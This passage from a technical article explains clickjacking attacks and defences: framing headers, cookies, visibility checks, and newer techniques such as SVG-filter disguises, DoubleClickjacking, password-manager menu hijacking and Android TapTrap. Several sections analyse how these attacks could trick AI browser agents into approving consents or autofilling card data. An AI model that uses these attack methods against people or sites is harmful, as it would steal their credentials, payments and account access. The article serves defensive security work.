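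None of these figures measures the share of dangerous buttons that are protected. A blog with no accounts has little for a clickjacker to target, and a bank might protect its payment pages but not its home page. In 2019, Calzavara and colleagues followed links into each of 10,000 sites and found a framing header somewhere on 5,835 of them. Their sites were more popular than most in the later surveys, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but checking only home pages probably misses many of these headers.

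Kopriva gives a reason for any organization to forbid framing, even if its site has no sensitive buttons. Phishers sometimes load a company's real website in a frame that fills the window and draw a fake login box over it. If the company's site sends a header that forbids framing, the victim sees the fake login box over a browser error message instead of the real site.

### Cookies as a partial defense

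Even if the target's site sends no framing header, cookie rules can weaken clickjacking by leaving the framed page logged out. If the site sets a cookie's SameSite attribute to Strict or Lax, the browser doesn't send that cookie to a frame inside another site's page, though it may if the value is None. Chrome treats cookies with no SameSite attribute as Lax, so many old sites gained this protection without changing anything. The browser considers all the ancestors here too, so in the example with the malicious advert, the payment page would load without its Strict or Lax cookies even though the outermost page belongs to the shop.

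Some browsers also restrict cookies in frames, however the site has marked them. Safari blocks them by default when the frame belongs to a different site from the page around it. Firefox partitions them, keeping a separate set for each site in the address bar. When a user logs in to bank.example in its own tab, the login cookie goes into the bank's own set. When evil.example frames the bank, Firefox uses the set for "bank.example inside evil.example", which is normally empty. Google planned for years to end cross-site cookies in Chrome but kept them, so a cookie marked None can still reach a frame there.

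Of the 314,878 sites in Helme's survey that set a cookie, 176,300 (56%) used SameSite. That number is hard to interpret as a measure of protection because it includes sites whose cookies are marked None, which SameSite does not protect, and omits sites that rely on Chrome's default. The crawler never logged in, so it would also have missed many of the cookies that matter.

Cookie rules leave several gaps. They work by site, which is broader than origin. For example, alice.host.example and pay.host.example normally count as the same site, so a customer's page on one subdomain may be able to frame the other with its cookies intact. The rules also don't help when the target needs no login, as with the Flash camera settings in the first public demonstration of clickjacking. A user might also log in inside the frame, which stores a working login in the frame's partitioned cookies. And a service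 whose buttons must recognize the user on other sites will deliberately mark its cookies SameSite=None. A site that wants to forbid framing should send the header and treat the cookie rules as a backup.

### When an agent is using the browser

The browser applies the framing headers while the page loads, before there is anything to click, so they work the same way for people and AI agents. If an agent visits evil.example and clicks the decoy, the click is harmless to the bank because the payment page isn't there. This holds whether the agent clicks by coordinates or picks an element from a list. Even if the agent is slow, the bank's button can't appear in the frame later unless the browser loads a page that permits framing.

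The headers are unusually dependable for agents, which can't reliably detect the attack themselves. But the target site has to send them, so an agent logged in to ten services has this protection only on the ones that do.

These defenses also require a browser that enforces them. Many agents run their browsers without a visible window, in headless mode. Rautenstrauch and colleagues controlled their desktop browsers with Selenium, a common automation tool, and got the same test results with and without a window. They also found that the code for reading security headers sits in the browser engine, the core that many browsers share, so a product built on an unmodified Chromium should behave like Chrome. They did not test any AI agent products.

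A harness can lose this protection if something removes the headers before the browser reads them. Browser extensions with permission to alter responses can do this, and some are made for framing pages that forbid it. Any such extension in a user's everyday browser would also affect an agent working there. A proxy between the site and the browser can remove the headers too. Calzavara and colleagues built a proxy that deletes X-Frame-Options headers and writes new ones to give all browsers the same protection. A proxy that deleted the headers without replacing them would let any site frame any page.

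A company might be tempted to remove sites' framing headers if it wants to show websites in a pane of its own web app while an agent works on them, because many sites wouldn't load there otherwise. The safer method is to run a complete browser on a server and send the user a picture of it. Each site then loads in its own tab, where its headers don't block it but still stop an attacker's page from framing it. To check whether a product removes the headers, users can have the agent open a test page that frames a page from another origin with `X-Frame-Options: DENY`. If the framed page appears, the headers aren't working.

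The agent's browser also has to receive the headers. *The Security Lottery* (2022) examined how a site can send different security policies depending on the browser's name, the network or the language setting. An agent's browser on a cloud server may differ from its user's browser in all three. Calzavara and colleagues found only five policies that were inconsistent because a site sent different versions to different browsers. But they had already excluded every page that sent its headers to some browsers and not to others, so their count would miss the worst cases.

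### Consent pages

On a consent page, a user chooses whether to let one program use their account with another service. The page is an attractive target for clickjacking because a single click on "Allow" can grant lasting access to the user's email or files. It is also easy to protect, because it can open in its own tab and rarely needs to appear in a frame.

AI agents have led to more of these pages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its security guidance covers proxy servers that connect many AI applications to a service such as a calendar. The calendar service may treat all of them as one program, the proxy. If the user has approved the proxy before, the service might skip its own consent page, and an attacker's application could get access without the user's agreement. The guidance calls this a confused deputy problem,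 the term Close also applied to clickjacking.

To prevent this, the guidance requires the proxy to show its own consent page for each application, with the application's name and the access it wants. The page must block framing through frame-ancestors or `X-Frame-Options: DENY`. Otherwise, an attacker could frame the consent page and trick the user into clicking "Allow". Blocking framing doesn't stop an agent from opening the consent page in a normal tab and approving the request itself.

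### Pages that have to be embedded

Some pages, such as video players and maps, are meant for other sites to frame, so DENY would break them. If the owner knows which sites will frame the page, frame-ancestors can list them. This works well for a payment form that a few hundred registered shops use.

A list of permitted sites works less well for a button that anyone may put on their website. Ross and Gondrom suggested that a page embedding a Facebook "Like" button could include its own address in the request, so that Facebook could check it against the sites expected to show that button. This would block unregistered sites, but if anyone can register, an attacker can too. The browser would then find the attacker's page on the list and load the button, even if the attacker had made it transparent.

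Ross and Gondrom's other example avoids the problem by moving the important click to a page that can't be framed. An online shop wants its affiliates, any of whom might be malicious, to show a "Buy this" button in a frame on their pages. Clicking the button only opens a confirmation page in the main window or a new one. The confirmation page sends X-Frame-Options, so nobody can use a frame to hide or cover it. If an affiliate hijacks a click on the first button, the victim sees an unexpected page but doesn't buy anything.

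A confirmation page adds a step for every genuine customer. That is acceptable for a purchase, but a "Like" button that opened one each time would lose much of its appeal. The owner of a button that has to work on any site with one click can't rely on knowing who is framing it and needs to know whether the user can see it.

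## How can a page that must be embedded check that it is visible?

Payment forms, login buttons and adverts often have to work in frames on sites that their owners don't control, so the useful protection is to refuse a click when the user can't see what they are clicking.

A framed page can't check alone whether it is visible. In an ordinary page, a script can look up which element is at a given point and so detect that something covers a button. A script in a cross-origin frame can't do this for elements in the outer page. Only the browser, or an extension with similar access, can determine how the two pages overlap.

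A publisher who embeds adverts in frames may be dishonest. *Trust is good, observation is best*, an explainer on web.dev, Google's site for web developers, describes a publisher who earns money for each click on an advert. The publisher makes the adverts transparent and lays them over a cat video. Everyone who tries to play the video clicks an advert they never saw, and the publisher gets paid until the advertising network notices.

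Huang and colleagues explained why several simple remedies fall short. Facebook asked for confirmation when a "Like" came from a blacklisted domain, but an attacker can get past the prompt by making the victim double-click. PayPal could put its "Pay" button in a random place each time, but an attacker could keep the victim clicking until one click hit the button. Gazelle, a research browser, drew all cross-origin frames opaque, which broke legitimate pages that used transparency.

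### ClearClick compares two pictures

Giorgio Maone released the first prototype of ClearClick on October 7, 2008, the day Aharonovsky published his webcam game. ClearClick was part of NoScript, Maone's security extension for Firefox, and he had designed and written it in a week.

*Hardening the Web with NoScript* (Maone, 2009) described how ClearClick worked. When a user clicked or typed in a cross-site frame, ClearClick held the event back and took one picture of that part of the window as the user saw it and another of the target alone, fully opaque. If the pictures matched, ClearClick let the event through. Otherwise, it showed both to the user and let them choose whether to go ahead.

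If an attacker placed a transparent payment frame over a game, one picture would show "Play" and the other "Pay". The comparison doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the target, so it can catch tricks that the defense's designer never thought of.

ClearClick allowed some transparency. In the forum thread *ClearClick Algorithm explanation*, Naman reported that it warned about a frame only when the frame's opacity was below 0.3. Maone replied that this threshold was arbitrary, and that users should be able to see what was happening at higher opacities. ClearClick also ignored covering elements that were too faint to hide what was behind them. An attacker could exploit this tolerance, since a faint button over a busy picture is easy to miss.

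Site owners didn't have to do anything to get this protection, which Maone considered its great advantage over X-Frame-Options. But without their help, ClearClick had to suspect every cross-site frame, and it raised false alarms on some sites. Elsewhere in his article, Maone warned that constant security questions can train users to permit everything, and ClearClick's warnings were questions of this kind. Another extension, ClickIDS, tried to reduce the false alarms by warning only when the clicked element overlapped another clickable one. Naman suggested much the same rule. According to Huang and colleagues, ClickIDS still raised some false alarms and missed targets that an attacker had cropped or partly covered.

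It is unclear whether ClearClick still exists. Firefox changed its extension system in 2017, and gHacks' *NoScript 10 WebExtension is out* (2017) reported that the rewritten NoScript lacked ClearClick and that Firefox didn't yet provide everything NoScript needed. Maone later told a user in adjfhnaileugfhdlkng's thread *Other NoScript features in 10?* that he was working on it. The extension's download page, Maone's *NoScript Security Suite*, still advertises ClearClick, but NoScript's *Usage* guide covers other cross-site protections and not ClearClick. The guide is more detailed than the download page and probably more up to date, so ClearClick needs testing before anyone relies on it.

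### InContext lets the site choose what to protect

Huang and colleagues' defense, InContext, also compares pictures, but only for elements that a site has marked as sensitive. This avoids ClearClick's false alarms on frames that don't need protection. If the pictures differ, the browser cancels the click without asking the user and notifies the site's script, which can respond in its own way.

Suppose Facebook has marked its "Like" button and a user clicks where the button is. The browser takes a screenshot through the operating system and cuts out the rectangle that the button occupies. It then draws the button alone on a blank surface and compares the two images. The operating system's screenshot includes other programs' windows and anything plug-ins draw, which a picture made by the browser could miss.

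The researchers considered two simpler designs. In the first, the browser would inspect the page's CSS, but pop-ups and Flash content could cover a button without any sign of it in the CSS. In the second, the site would supply a picture of the button in advance. This fails because browsers draw the same button slightly differently and some content changes, such as the amount in a checkout form.

InContext also prevents the outer page from rotating or resizing a marked element. The element can't contain transparent parts, because a decoy might show through them. Scripts can't request a comparison whenever they like, because an attacker could lay a transparent frame over another site's page, ask whether the pictures matched, and work out what the pixels underneath looked like.

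The researchers built the picture comparison into Internet Explorer 9 and measured how much delay and memory use it added for five elements. It delayed a click on a "Like" button by 12 milliseconds and a click on a PayPal checkout form by 31, and it used 5 to 16 megabytes of extra memory. Most of the delay came from taking the screenshot, and the researchers had not tried to make the code faster. Few people would notice a delay of this size on an occasional sensitive click.

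Experiments with Mechanical Turk participants simulated InContext's defenses against false cursors and badly timed clicks. Freezing the screen around the target when the real cursor came within 20 pixels reduced the number of people fooled by the false-cursor attack from 31 of 72 to 3 of 72. Requiring the pointer to leave a newly appeared target and enter it again stopped the double-click attack on all 88 people in that group. Nobody tested the picture comparison on people. It needs such a test less because it doesn't rely on a person noticing anything, but its rate of false alarms on real sites remains unknown.

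### The W3C drafts

The W3C began work on a user-interface security specification based on InContext. A site would opt in, and browsers would then check clicks on its framed pages. Maone told Naman that an opt-in check could be stricter than ClearClick, for example by allowing no transparency.

Browsers never adopted the drafts as a standard feature, probably in part because the comparison is difficult. A browser has to know exactly what reached the screen, and W3C's *Intersection Observer* (2023), a specification for a simpler visibility check, expressly leaves out pixel-accurate information. The stated reason is that some browser designs make this information hard to obtain efficiently, particularly when pages use filters or 3D graphics. InContext's 31 milliseconds came from one prototype on one operating system, but a standard also has to work on phones and in browsers with quite different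 designs.

### What Intersection Observer v2 reports

Intersection Observer is a browser feature that lets a page detect when an element scrolls into view. Pages use it to delay loading an image until the reader scrolls near it. It works inside cross-origin frames, but the original version doesn't check whether an element is transparent or covered. It therefore treats a payment frame at zero opacity as fully in view if the frame lies within the window.

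Version 2, which Chrome has had since 2019, can also check for these. A page requests this with two new settings:

```
new IntersectionObserver(handleReport, {
  threshold: 1.0,
  trackVisibility: true,
  delay: 100
});
```

With a threshold of 1.0, the browser reports when the element comes fully into view or stops being fully in view. Setting `trackVisibility` to true makes the browser also check whether the element is covered or altered by visual effects. The `delay` is the minimum time between reports, in milliseconds, and must be at least 100 when visibility tracking is on. MDN's *IntersectionObserver* page explains that the visibility check takes a lot of computation and the delay keeps it from running too often.

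Each report then includes a value called `isVisible`. The browser sets it to true only if it can guarantee that nothing covers the element and no effect hides or alters it. web.dev lists what makes it false:

| Property | `isVisible` is false if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The element or a box that contains it is even slightly transparent | An opacity of 0.99 |
| Filters | The element or a box that contains it has any filter | A grayscale filter of 0.01% |
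| Transforms | The page has rotated, skewed, shrunk or unevenly stretched the element | A button at half its normal size |
| Occlusion | The browser can't guarantee that other page content leaves the element fully uncovered | An opaque decoy on top |

The rule on transforms has a short mathematical form. A two-dimensional transform moves the point (x, y) to (x′, y′), where:

x′ = ax + cy + e

y′ = bx + dy + f

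The numbers e and f shift the element, which is harmless. The other four rotate, skew or resize it. The element passes only if b = c = 0 and a = d ≥ 1, so a page can move the element or enlarge it evenly. An attacker could enlarge a payment form until only a blank corner of its button fits in the window, but the form would then fail the threshold of 1.0 because it would no longer be entirely in view.

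### Why the browser may only err in one direction

The specification lets a browser report a visible element as hidden, but not the reverse. A browser can therefore treat each element as a rectangle and check whether the rectangles overlap, which is faster than examining every pixel.

Suppose a payment button covers the area from x = 400 to 600 and y = 400 to 440, and a round "Sale!" badge near its top right corner is centered at (625, 375) with a radius of 30. The button's corner at (600, 400) is √(25² + 25²), or about 35, from the badge's center, so the badge doesn't touch the button. But the smallest square around the badge runs from x = 595 to 655 and y = 345 to 405, which overlaps the button's corner by 5 pixels each way. A browser that compares rectangles would set `isVisible` to false, although a person could see the whole button.

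This mistake costs the shop some sales until someone moves the badge. Wrongly reporting "visible" would be much worse, because an attacker chooses the layout. If even one unusual combination of styles made a hidden button count as visible, attackers could use it on as many pages as they liked. Wrongly reporting "hidden" gives attackers very little, since they can already stop the widget from working by leaving it out of the page.

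The rule also makes it safe for the browser to give the result to scripts, whereas InContext had to hide its comparison from them. The test uses positions and styles rather than the colors of another site's pixels, so the script in the frame learns only whether the browser can guarantee that its own element is visible.

### A payment button that waits

If a payment widget accepted every click while `isVisible` was true, an attacker could still uncover the payment button just before an expected click. web.dev's sample code for an advert therefore counts a click only after the advert has been visible for 800 milliseconds. A payment company could use the same method.

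Suppose shop.example frames a payment widget whose script stores the time when the widget last became visible. The script clears this time when the browser reports `isVisible` as false. On each click, it checks how long the widget has been visible. The following timeline assumes that the browser reports each change immediately.

| Time | Event | A click at this moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The widget loads under an opaque decoy | Ignored, because the widget has not been visible |
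| 2,000 ms | The outer page removes the decoy | Ignored, because the widget has only just appeared |
| 2,300 ms | No change | Ignored, after 300 ms of visibility |
| 2,900 ms | No change | Accepted, after 900 ms of visibility |
| 3,000 ms | The decoy returns | Ignored, and the count has to start again |

The reports arrive slightly late. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the decoy could return just after one report, and a click 50 milliseconds later would still count. This is little danger to a person, who can't notice a new decoy and click it that quickly. But a developer who lengthens the delay to save battery power makes the reports more out of date.

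The script should watch the whole widget, including the recipient and the amount. If it watched only the "Pay" button, an attacker could cover the amount and leave the button visible, as in Huang and colleagues' PayPal example.

The widget also has to block payment when its visibility check can't run. An attacker can disable the check by putting the widget in a sandboxed frame that blocks scripts. If the button is part of an ordinary HTML form and the sandbox still allows forms, a click could then submit the payment unchecked. To prevent this, the widget should make payment possible only through its script, so that the button does nothing when scripts are blocked.

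### Which browsers support it

Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists support in Chrome from version 74 and Edge from version 79, but none in Firefox or Safari. It reports that about 9% of page loads use the feature, based on Chrome's statistics. That is a lot for a specialized feature, but the figure doesn't measure how many buttons it protects. A few advertising scripts that run on many sites could account for most of the use.

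Mozilla doesn't seem to object to the idea. In *IntersectionObserver V2*, szager-chromium (2018) asked for Mozilla's position, and the request eventually received the label "positive". In the discussion about shipping the feature in Chrome, Mike West called it "our best available shot" at letting sites combine frames without exposing them to clickjacking. He also shared L. David Baron's concern that the feature might not work the same way in different browsers. The one-sided rule allows such differences. A browser that compares rectangles would reject the button beside the round badge, but one that examines pixels could accept it.

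The standard is unfinished. The draft W3C published in October 2023 contains neither `trackVisibility` nor `isVisible`, although MDN links to a specification entry for `trackVisibility`, presumably in a newer editors' version. W3C's list of issues includes what a browser should do if a page requests visibility tracking with a threshold other than 1. Developers can avoid that uncertainty by using 1.

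A site also has to decide what to do in a browser without version 2. The sample code from web.dev treats the element as visible there, so in Firefox and Safari it would accept clicks on a transparent frame. An advertising network might choose this because it would otherwise have to reject every click from those browsers. For payments, falling back on a separate confirmation page would be safer, as in Ross and Gondrom's "Buy this" example. Customers using Chrome could then pay in one step, and the others would need two.

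### What a visible widget can still miss

Version 2 catches both standard ways to hide a target: a transparent frame in front of a decoy, and an opaque decoy that lets clicks through. It can miss an invisible layer that an attacker puts over a visible button to catch clicks. A browser test in the source code on Searchfox specifies that a covering element with zero opacity should not affect visibility, so `isVisible` can stay true while the attacker's layer takes every click.

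The check also examines less of the screen than InContext's would. It looks only for other page content, so it can't guarantee that a separate window isn't covering part of the widget. It also has no equivalent of InContext's rules about cursors, so a false cursor elsewhere on the page can still mislead someone about where they are clicking.

`isVisible` also doesn't show whether the page around the widget is misleading. A dishonest site can display a genuine, uncovered "Pay $40" button beside the words "Press Pay to start your free trial. We won't charge you." The browser will correctly report that the button is visible. Showing the recipient and amount inside the frame helps, because the outer page can't change them without covering them, but the user still has to read them and believe them over the surrounding text.

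### When an agent clicks

The browser calculates visibility from its own layout and styles, so the check works without a person watching or even a monitor. If an attacker places a transparent payment widget over a decoy and an agent clicks the decoy, the widget's script receives the click and rejects it, as it would a person's. This protects against a mistake that the agent can't detect from its screenshot, and it requires no changes to the model or the harness.

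The check also applies to element-bound clicks. A harness might activate the "Pay" button directly, without a hit test, while a cookie banner covers it. The click would reach the widget, but the script would find that the widget was not visible and ignore the click, even though the agent had chosen the right button. A clear message inside the widget would help, because otherwise the agent might assume the payment had gone through, or keep clicking.

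The method doesn't require a visible browser window, so it should work in a headless browser that uses an unmodified Chromium engine. But web.dev doesn't discuss headless or remote browsers, and a harness that pauses a page's rendering between actions could delay the reports. A company that depends on the check should test it in the browsers that agents use. If the widget starts out treating itself as hidden, missing reports will block payments instead of letting hidden clicks through.

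In a remote browser, `isVisible` describes the page as rendered on the server, which may differ from what the user or the model sees. The product might show its user a cropped picture of the page, or draw its own controls over part of it. The harness might also shrink the screenshot before sending it to the model. Version 2 rejects a widget that the outer page has shrunk to half size, but it can't detect that the harness has halved the whole screenshot. The recipient's name could then be too blurred for the model to read, even though the browser reports the widget as fully visible.

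InContext would be harder to use with agents. It needs a screenshot from the operating system, and a headless browser may have no display to capture. Its rule about moving the pointer out of a target and back in could also reject clicks from a harness that sends them without moving the pointer. If the harness captured ClearClick's warning, the model would have to choose between heeding an unfamiliar dialog and continuing its task.

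The waiting time protects people better than agents. If an attacker uncovers the widget after the agent takes its screenshot but more than 800 milliseconds before it clicks, the script will accept the click, even though the model chose where to click from a screenshot that showed the decoy.

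## Which attacks get past the framing headers?

X-Frame-Options and frame-ancestors keep a page out of other sites' frames. They don't protect a page whose owner allows framing, or stop an attacker who hides a control without using a frame. Since late 2024, researchers have published four attacks that exploit these gaps. One disguises a page that allows framing. The others use a second browser window, the menus that password managers add to web pages, and the animations between screens on Android phones.

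### Disguising a framed page with SVG filters

Classic clickjacking works best on targets that need only one or two clicks. A target that requires the user to open a dialog, tick a box and confirm is harder, because the outer page's script can't see inside a cross-origin frame and the attacker has to guess when each step has finished. If the user misses the box, the attacker's decoys no longer match the real page.

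In lyra.horse's *SVG clickjacking* (2025), security researcher Lyra Rebane describes a way she found to make the decoy respond to what happens in the frame. SVG, a format for drawing graphics in web pages, includes filters that can blur, recolor or otherwise process what a page displays. Rebane had used them to imitate the glass effect in Apple's new interface, and was surprised to find that they also worked on a frame from another origin.

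The simplest use of a filter is to hide parts of the framed page. Suppose a password box contains gray hint text with a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A filter multiplies every brightness by 4 and caps the result at 1. The hint turns white and disappears into the background, while the black text that the user types stays at 0. An attacker could disguise a "set a new password" box this way and persuade the user to type a password the attacker has chosen.

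Filters can also make decisions. One filter step crops a few pixels from the frame and another spreads their color across the whole image. Multiplying the brightness by 100 then turns everything except near-black into white, which gives a yes-or-no answer about those pixels. If white (1) means yes and black (0) means no, ordinary blending operations can combine the answers:

NOT a = |1 − a|

a AND b = a × b

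a OR b = a + b, cut off at 1

An attacker can build any logic circuit from these, although a complicated one slows the browser down. Rebane built a circuit that adds binary digits to prove the point. In another demonstration, the filter checks the real page's progress and covers it with a matching picture:

| What the filter finds in the framed page | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| No dialog and no final message | A prompt to click the first button |
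| A dialog that is still loading | A loading screen |
| A loaded dialog with an empty checkbox | A prompt to tick the box |
| A loaded dialog with a ticked checkbox | A prompt to click the last button |
| No dialog, but the final message is present | An end screen |

The attacker's script can't read the filter's output, which goes only to the screen. Modern browsers also take the same time to run a filter whatever the pixels contain, so the script can't infer the output by timing it. To steal information, the attacker has to get the user to pass it on. A filter can distort a secret code to look like a CAPTCHA, so that the user types it into the attacker's page. A filter could also draw a QR code for a web address that contains the stolen data. If the user scans it and opens the link, the data reaches the attacker's server. Rebane built a working QR code generator out of filters, but her demonstration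 encoded only the number of seconds a visitor had spent on the page.

She carried out a full clickjacking attack on Google Docs. The user clicked a "Generate Document" button, typed a supposed CAPTCHA into a text box that really belonged to Google Docs, and clicked again to finish. The filter hid the box's hints and suggestions and adapted to its loading screens. Google paid her $3,133.70 for the report. This is good evidence that the technique works on a real product, though it doesn't show how many people would fall for it.

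A commenter on Rebane's Firefox bug report argued that the attack would have failed if Google Docs had been able to forbid framing on that page, and that an attacker can already cover a frame with ordinary page elements (rebane2001, in *SVG filters can be applied to cross-origin iframes, enabling SVG clickjacking*). Rebane answered that ordinary elements can't read the pixels underneath and react to them. Both seem right, since the header can't protect pages that have to work in frames.

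Safari had blocked these filters on cross-origin frames in 2017, according to the same bug report. Chromium's developers first told Rebane that protecting the page was the site's responsibility, then gave the problem a higher priority. In April 2026, Chivukula proposed adding a restriction to the CSS specification for filters in *Document Clickjacking Attacks*. In the launch notice for Chromium, Chivukula called the change a security fix and left open banning only some filters later. Chrome 150, released on June 30, stops SVG filters from affecting cross-origin frames, sandboxed frames and embedded plugins such as PDF viewers, according to Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 150* (2026). The framed page still appears, but without the filter.

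The change probably breaks few legitimate sites. Judging by usage figures for Firefox 145 in the bug report, about 6 in 100,000 pages on desktop and 38 in 100,000 on Android applied a filter to a cross-origin frame. Firefox still allowed the filters in April 2026, when Mozilla was considering the same restriction. It also lacked version 2 of Intersection Observer, which would have reported a filtered widget as not visible, so an embedded payment button in Firefox had neither protection. In every browser, attackers can still use the older transparency and decoy tricks on pages that allow framing.

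### Swapping windows during a double-click

DoubleClickjacking, which security researcher Paulos Yibelo published in December 2024, works without a frame. The attacker opens the target page as the main page of a browser window, where framing headers don't apply. The target is typically a consent page with an "Allow" button.

The user clicks a button on the attacker's page, which opens a second window in front of the first. The second window shows a request to double-click, perhaps presented as a check for robots. Browsers let a new window redirect the window that opened it, so the attacker sends the first window to the consent page while the user reads the request. The attacker positions the request so that "Allow" is directly behind the place where the user will double-click.

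A double-click consists of two presses and two releases of the mouse button. The attacker's window closes on the first press:

| Mouse event | What happens |
|---|---|
| First press | The front window receives it and closes |
| First release | The consent page is now exposed, but a release without a press doesn't count as a click |
| Second press | The press lands on "Allow" |
| Second release | The click on "Allow" is complete |

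The attack works with slow and fast double-clicks because the window closes as soon as the user presses the button, without waiting for a complete click.

Yibelo says the attack also gets past SameSite cookies, both Lax and Strict. This is clearly right for Lax cookies, since browsers send them when another site opens a page in the main window. The claim looks too broad for Strict cookies. Browsers normally withhold them in that situation, so a site that relies on them should show a logged-out page, unless the page reloads itself and the browser then includes the cookies.

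Yibelo demonstrated account takeovers on Salesforce, Slack and Shopify. He also built versions of the attack that approved transactions in cryptocurrency wallet extensions and turned off a VPN. He believes that almost every site without a specific defense is vulnerable, but he doesn't say how many he tested.

Paulos Yibelo, who disclosed DoubleClickjacking, didn't measure how often people fall for it. The closest evidence is from a double-click attack that Huang and colleagues tested, which tricked nearly half of the participants even though its pop-up often loaded too slowly to catch the second click. DoubleClickjacking avoids that delay by loading the target page beforehand, so it might succeed more often.

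Yibelo's main countermeasure is a script that keeps a page's form buttons disabled until the user moves the mouse or presses the Tab key. In the attack, the second click arrives on a page where the mouse has not yet moved, so it hits a disabled button. Dropbox, Stripe and GitHub use similar scripts. Some of the other sites he contacted fixed the problem, and some chose not to.

The script is easy to add, but a small hand movement between the two clicks could be enough to enable every button. It also doesn't protect devices without a hovering pointer, such as most phones, where an attacker could ask for a double tap. A short delay, which almost completely stopped Huang and colleagues' attack, would help in both cases. Against DoubleClickjacking, a site has to start the delay when its window comes to the front, because the page may have finished loading behind the attacker's window long before.

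Yibelo would prefer browsers to handle this. He suggested a new header that a site could use to ask the browser to limit rapid window switching during a double-click. Sites would then not have to write their own scripts, just as X-Frame-Options spared them from writing frame-busting scripts.

### Hiding a password manager's menu

A password manager stores a user's logins, and often their credit card details and addresses. Its browser extension detects forms and offers to fill them in, usually through a small menu beside the field. Many extensions insert this menu into the page's DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's tree of the page's elements, so the page's own scripts can change how the menu looks.

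Marek Tóth, an independent security researcher, presented an attack on these menus at the DEF CON 33 security conference in August 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). He calls it DOM-based extension clickjacking. The attacker's page contains a form with credit card fields. When the extension adds its menu, the page makes the menu invisible and arranges for the user's next click to land on it. The user might think they are closing a cookie banner. The extension then fills in the form, and the attacker's script reads the card number from it.

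Framing headers can't help, because the attacker's page is open in its own tab and the extension itself adds the menu. The attack also reveals more than ordinary clickjacking because the extension copies the user's secret into a form that the attacker controls, whereas an attacker who frames a bank's page still can't read the account balance.

Tóth said that one click anywhere on a malicious site could expose card details, personal data and logins, including the one-time codes used for two-factor authentication. But password managers normally offer a saved login only on the site it belongs to, so an attacker needs to run code on that site, or on a related domain that the password manager accepts, to steal it. Cards and addresses aren't tied to a site, so the extension may offer them on any page with a suitable form. Ben Koo warned in a vulnerability note for CERT/CC, which coordinates responses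 to software flaws, that users could also encounter the attack on compromised trusted sites.

1Password (2025) reported that the problem affected every version of its browser extension before 8.11.7.2, which it submitted to the browser stores in August 2025. The update let users turn on an "Ask before filling" alert for more item types. 1Password still counts an item type as affected if the user leaves the alert off, and says that no comprehensive technical fix exists. CERT/CC also concluded that no single party can eliminate the problem, and divided the work among web developers, password-manager companies and users.

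That division makes sense for compromised sites, where a developer's precautions might keep the attacker's code out. It doesn't help on a site the attacker owns, where protection has to come from the extension or the user. An alert is useful only if the page can't hide it too, so it is safest in a window outside the page. An extension could also stop adding menus to pages and require the user to open it from the browser's toolbar, which a web page can't restyle, but this would remove much of the convenience people want from autofill. Koo similarly advises worried users to limit autofill or turn it off.

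### Invisible screens on Android

The phone equivalent of clickjacking is called tapjacking. An Android app can get permission to draw over other apps, for example to show a floating chat bubble. A malicious app can abuse this by drawing a decoy over a permission dialog and letting the user's taps pass through to the dialog.

If a visible window from another app covers the point where the user taps, Android marks the touch as obscured. The app underneath can check for this mark or have Android discard all such touches. Since version 12, Android has also blocked most taps that pass through another app's overlay, even if the app underneath does neither. Exceptions include overlays that are transparent enough for the user to see what is behind them.

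These rules detect something on top of the target. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, 2025) describes an attack of the same name in which the target itself is on top. When one app opens another, Android normally plays a short animation, such as a fade or a slide, but the first app can replace it with its own. A malicious app chooses a slow animation that keeps the new screen almost or completely transparent. The new screen is already in the foreground and receives every tap, but the user still sees the old one.

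The researchers demonstrated this with a game in which players tap bugs on the screen, according to TU Wien Informatics, the faculty where some of them work. The game opens another app, such as a browser, and places each bug over the spot the attacker wants the player to tap. The malicious app needs no permissions. By choosing which screen to open, an attacker can get the user to grant access to sensitive data or even wipe the phone.

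In one study, all 20 participants failed to notice at least one version of the attack. The sample is small, and participants may have noticed other versions, but the result shows that careful attention isn't a dependable defense.

TapTrap also threatens websites, because an Android app can open a web page through a browser feature called Custom Tabs and choose the animation. The page opens at the top level, so framing headers don't apply. For example, a user could tap a hidden browser prompt and let a website use the camera. The researchers' work led to two entries in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws. Their notes list Chrome before version 135.0.7049.52 and Firefox before version 136 as vulnerable.

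Updating the browser protects pages and prompts that open in Custom Tabs, but other apps and Android's own dialogs need a fix in Android or in each app. Red Hot Cyber reported in July 2025, after those browser versions came out, that the attack still worked on Android 15 and 16.

### What changes when an agent clicks

The researchers tested these attacks on people and ordinary software, not on AI agents. The attacks' effect on an agent has to be inferred from how they work, and much of it depends on the harness.

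SVG clickjacking should carry over to agents most directly. The filter changes the pixels before the harness takes its screenshot, so the model sees the same disguise as a person. An agent takes a new screenshot after each action and would see the fake page respond as expected, with loading screens and ticked boxes. It might also copy out a disguised code if the page called it a CAPTCHA. Chrome's fix protects an agent only if its browser includes it, and some agent products come with their own copy of Chromium, which may be older than version 150. The filter doesn't alter the framed page's code, so a harness that also reads the list of elements would find the real labels.

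With DoubleClickjacking, the result depends on how the harness sends a double-click. If it sends the double-click as one action through the operating system, the second click goes to whatever is at that position on the screen, which could be "Allow", although the click might arrive before the front window has finished closing. If the harness sends two single clicks and takes a screenshot between them, the model can see the consent page and stop. Without that screenshot, the second click can hit "Allow" even if it comes several seconds later.

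A harness that uses the browser's automation interface is probably safer here. It normally sends each input to a particular tab, so when the attacker's window closes, the second click fails with an error. This protection disappears if the harness responds to the error by switching to the remaining window and repeating the click.

With an agent, Yibelo's script could allow a click it should block or block one it should allow. Many harnesses move the pointer to the chosen position before each click. If a harness does this before the second click, the consent page may register the movement and enable its buttons, letting the attack succeed. A harness that activates buttons directly, without moving a pointer, may find them disabled even when the user has asked the agent to approve the request. The harness could press Tab first to enable them, but then enabled buttons would no longer be evidence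 that anyone intended the click.

Password managers are a larger risk if an agent works in the user's everyday browser. The extension may be unlocked, and a single click on the wrong page could fill in the user's card details. An "Ask before filling" alert outside the page would not appear in a screenshot of the page alone, so the agent might get stuck, but the card details would stay safe. If the harness captures the whole desktop, the model can see the alert and might approve it to continue the task. It is safer to run the agent in a separate browser profile without the extension and to give it only the logins the task requires.

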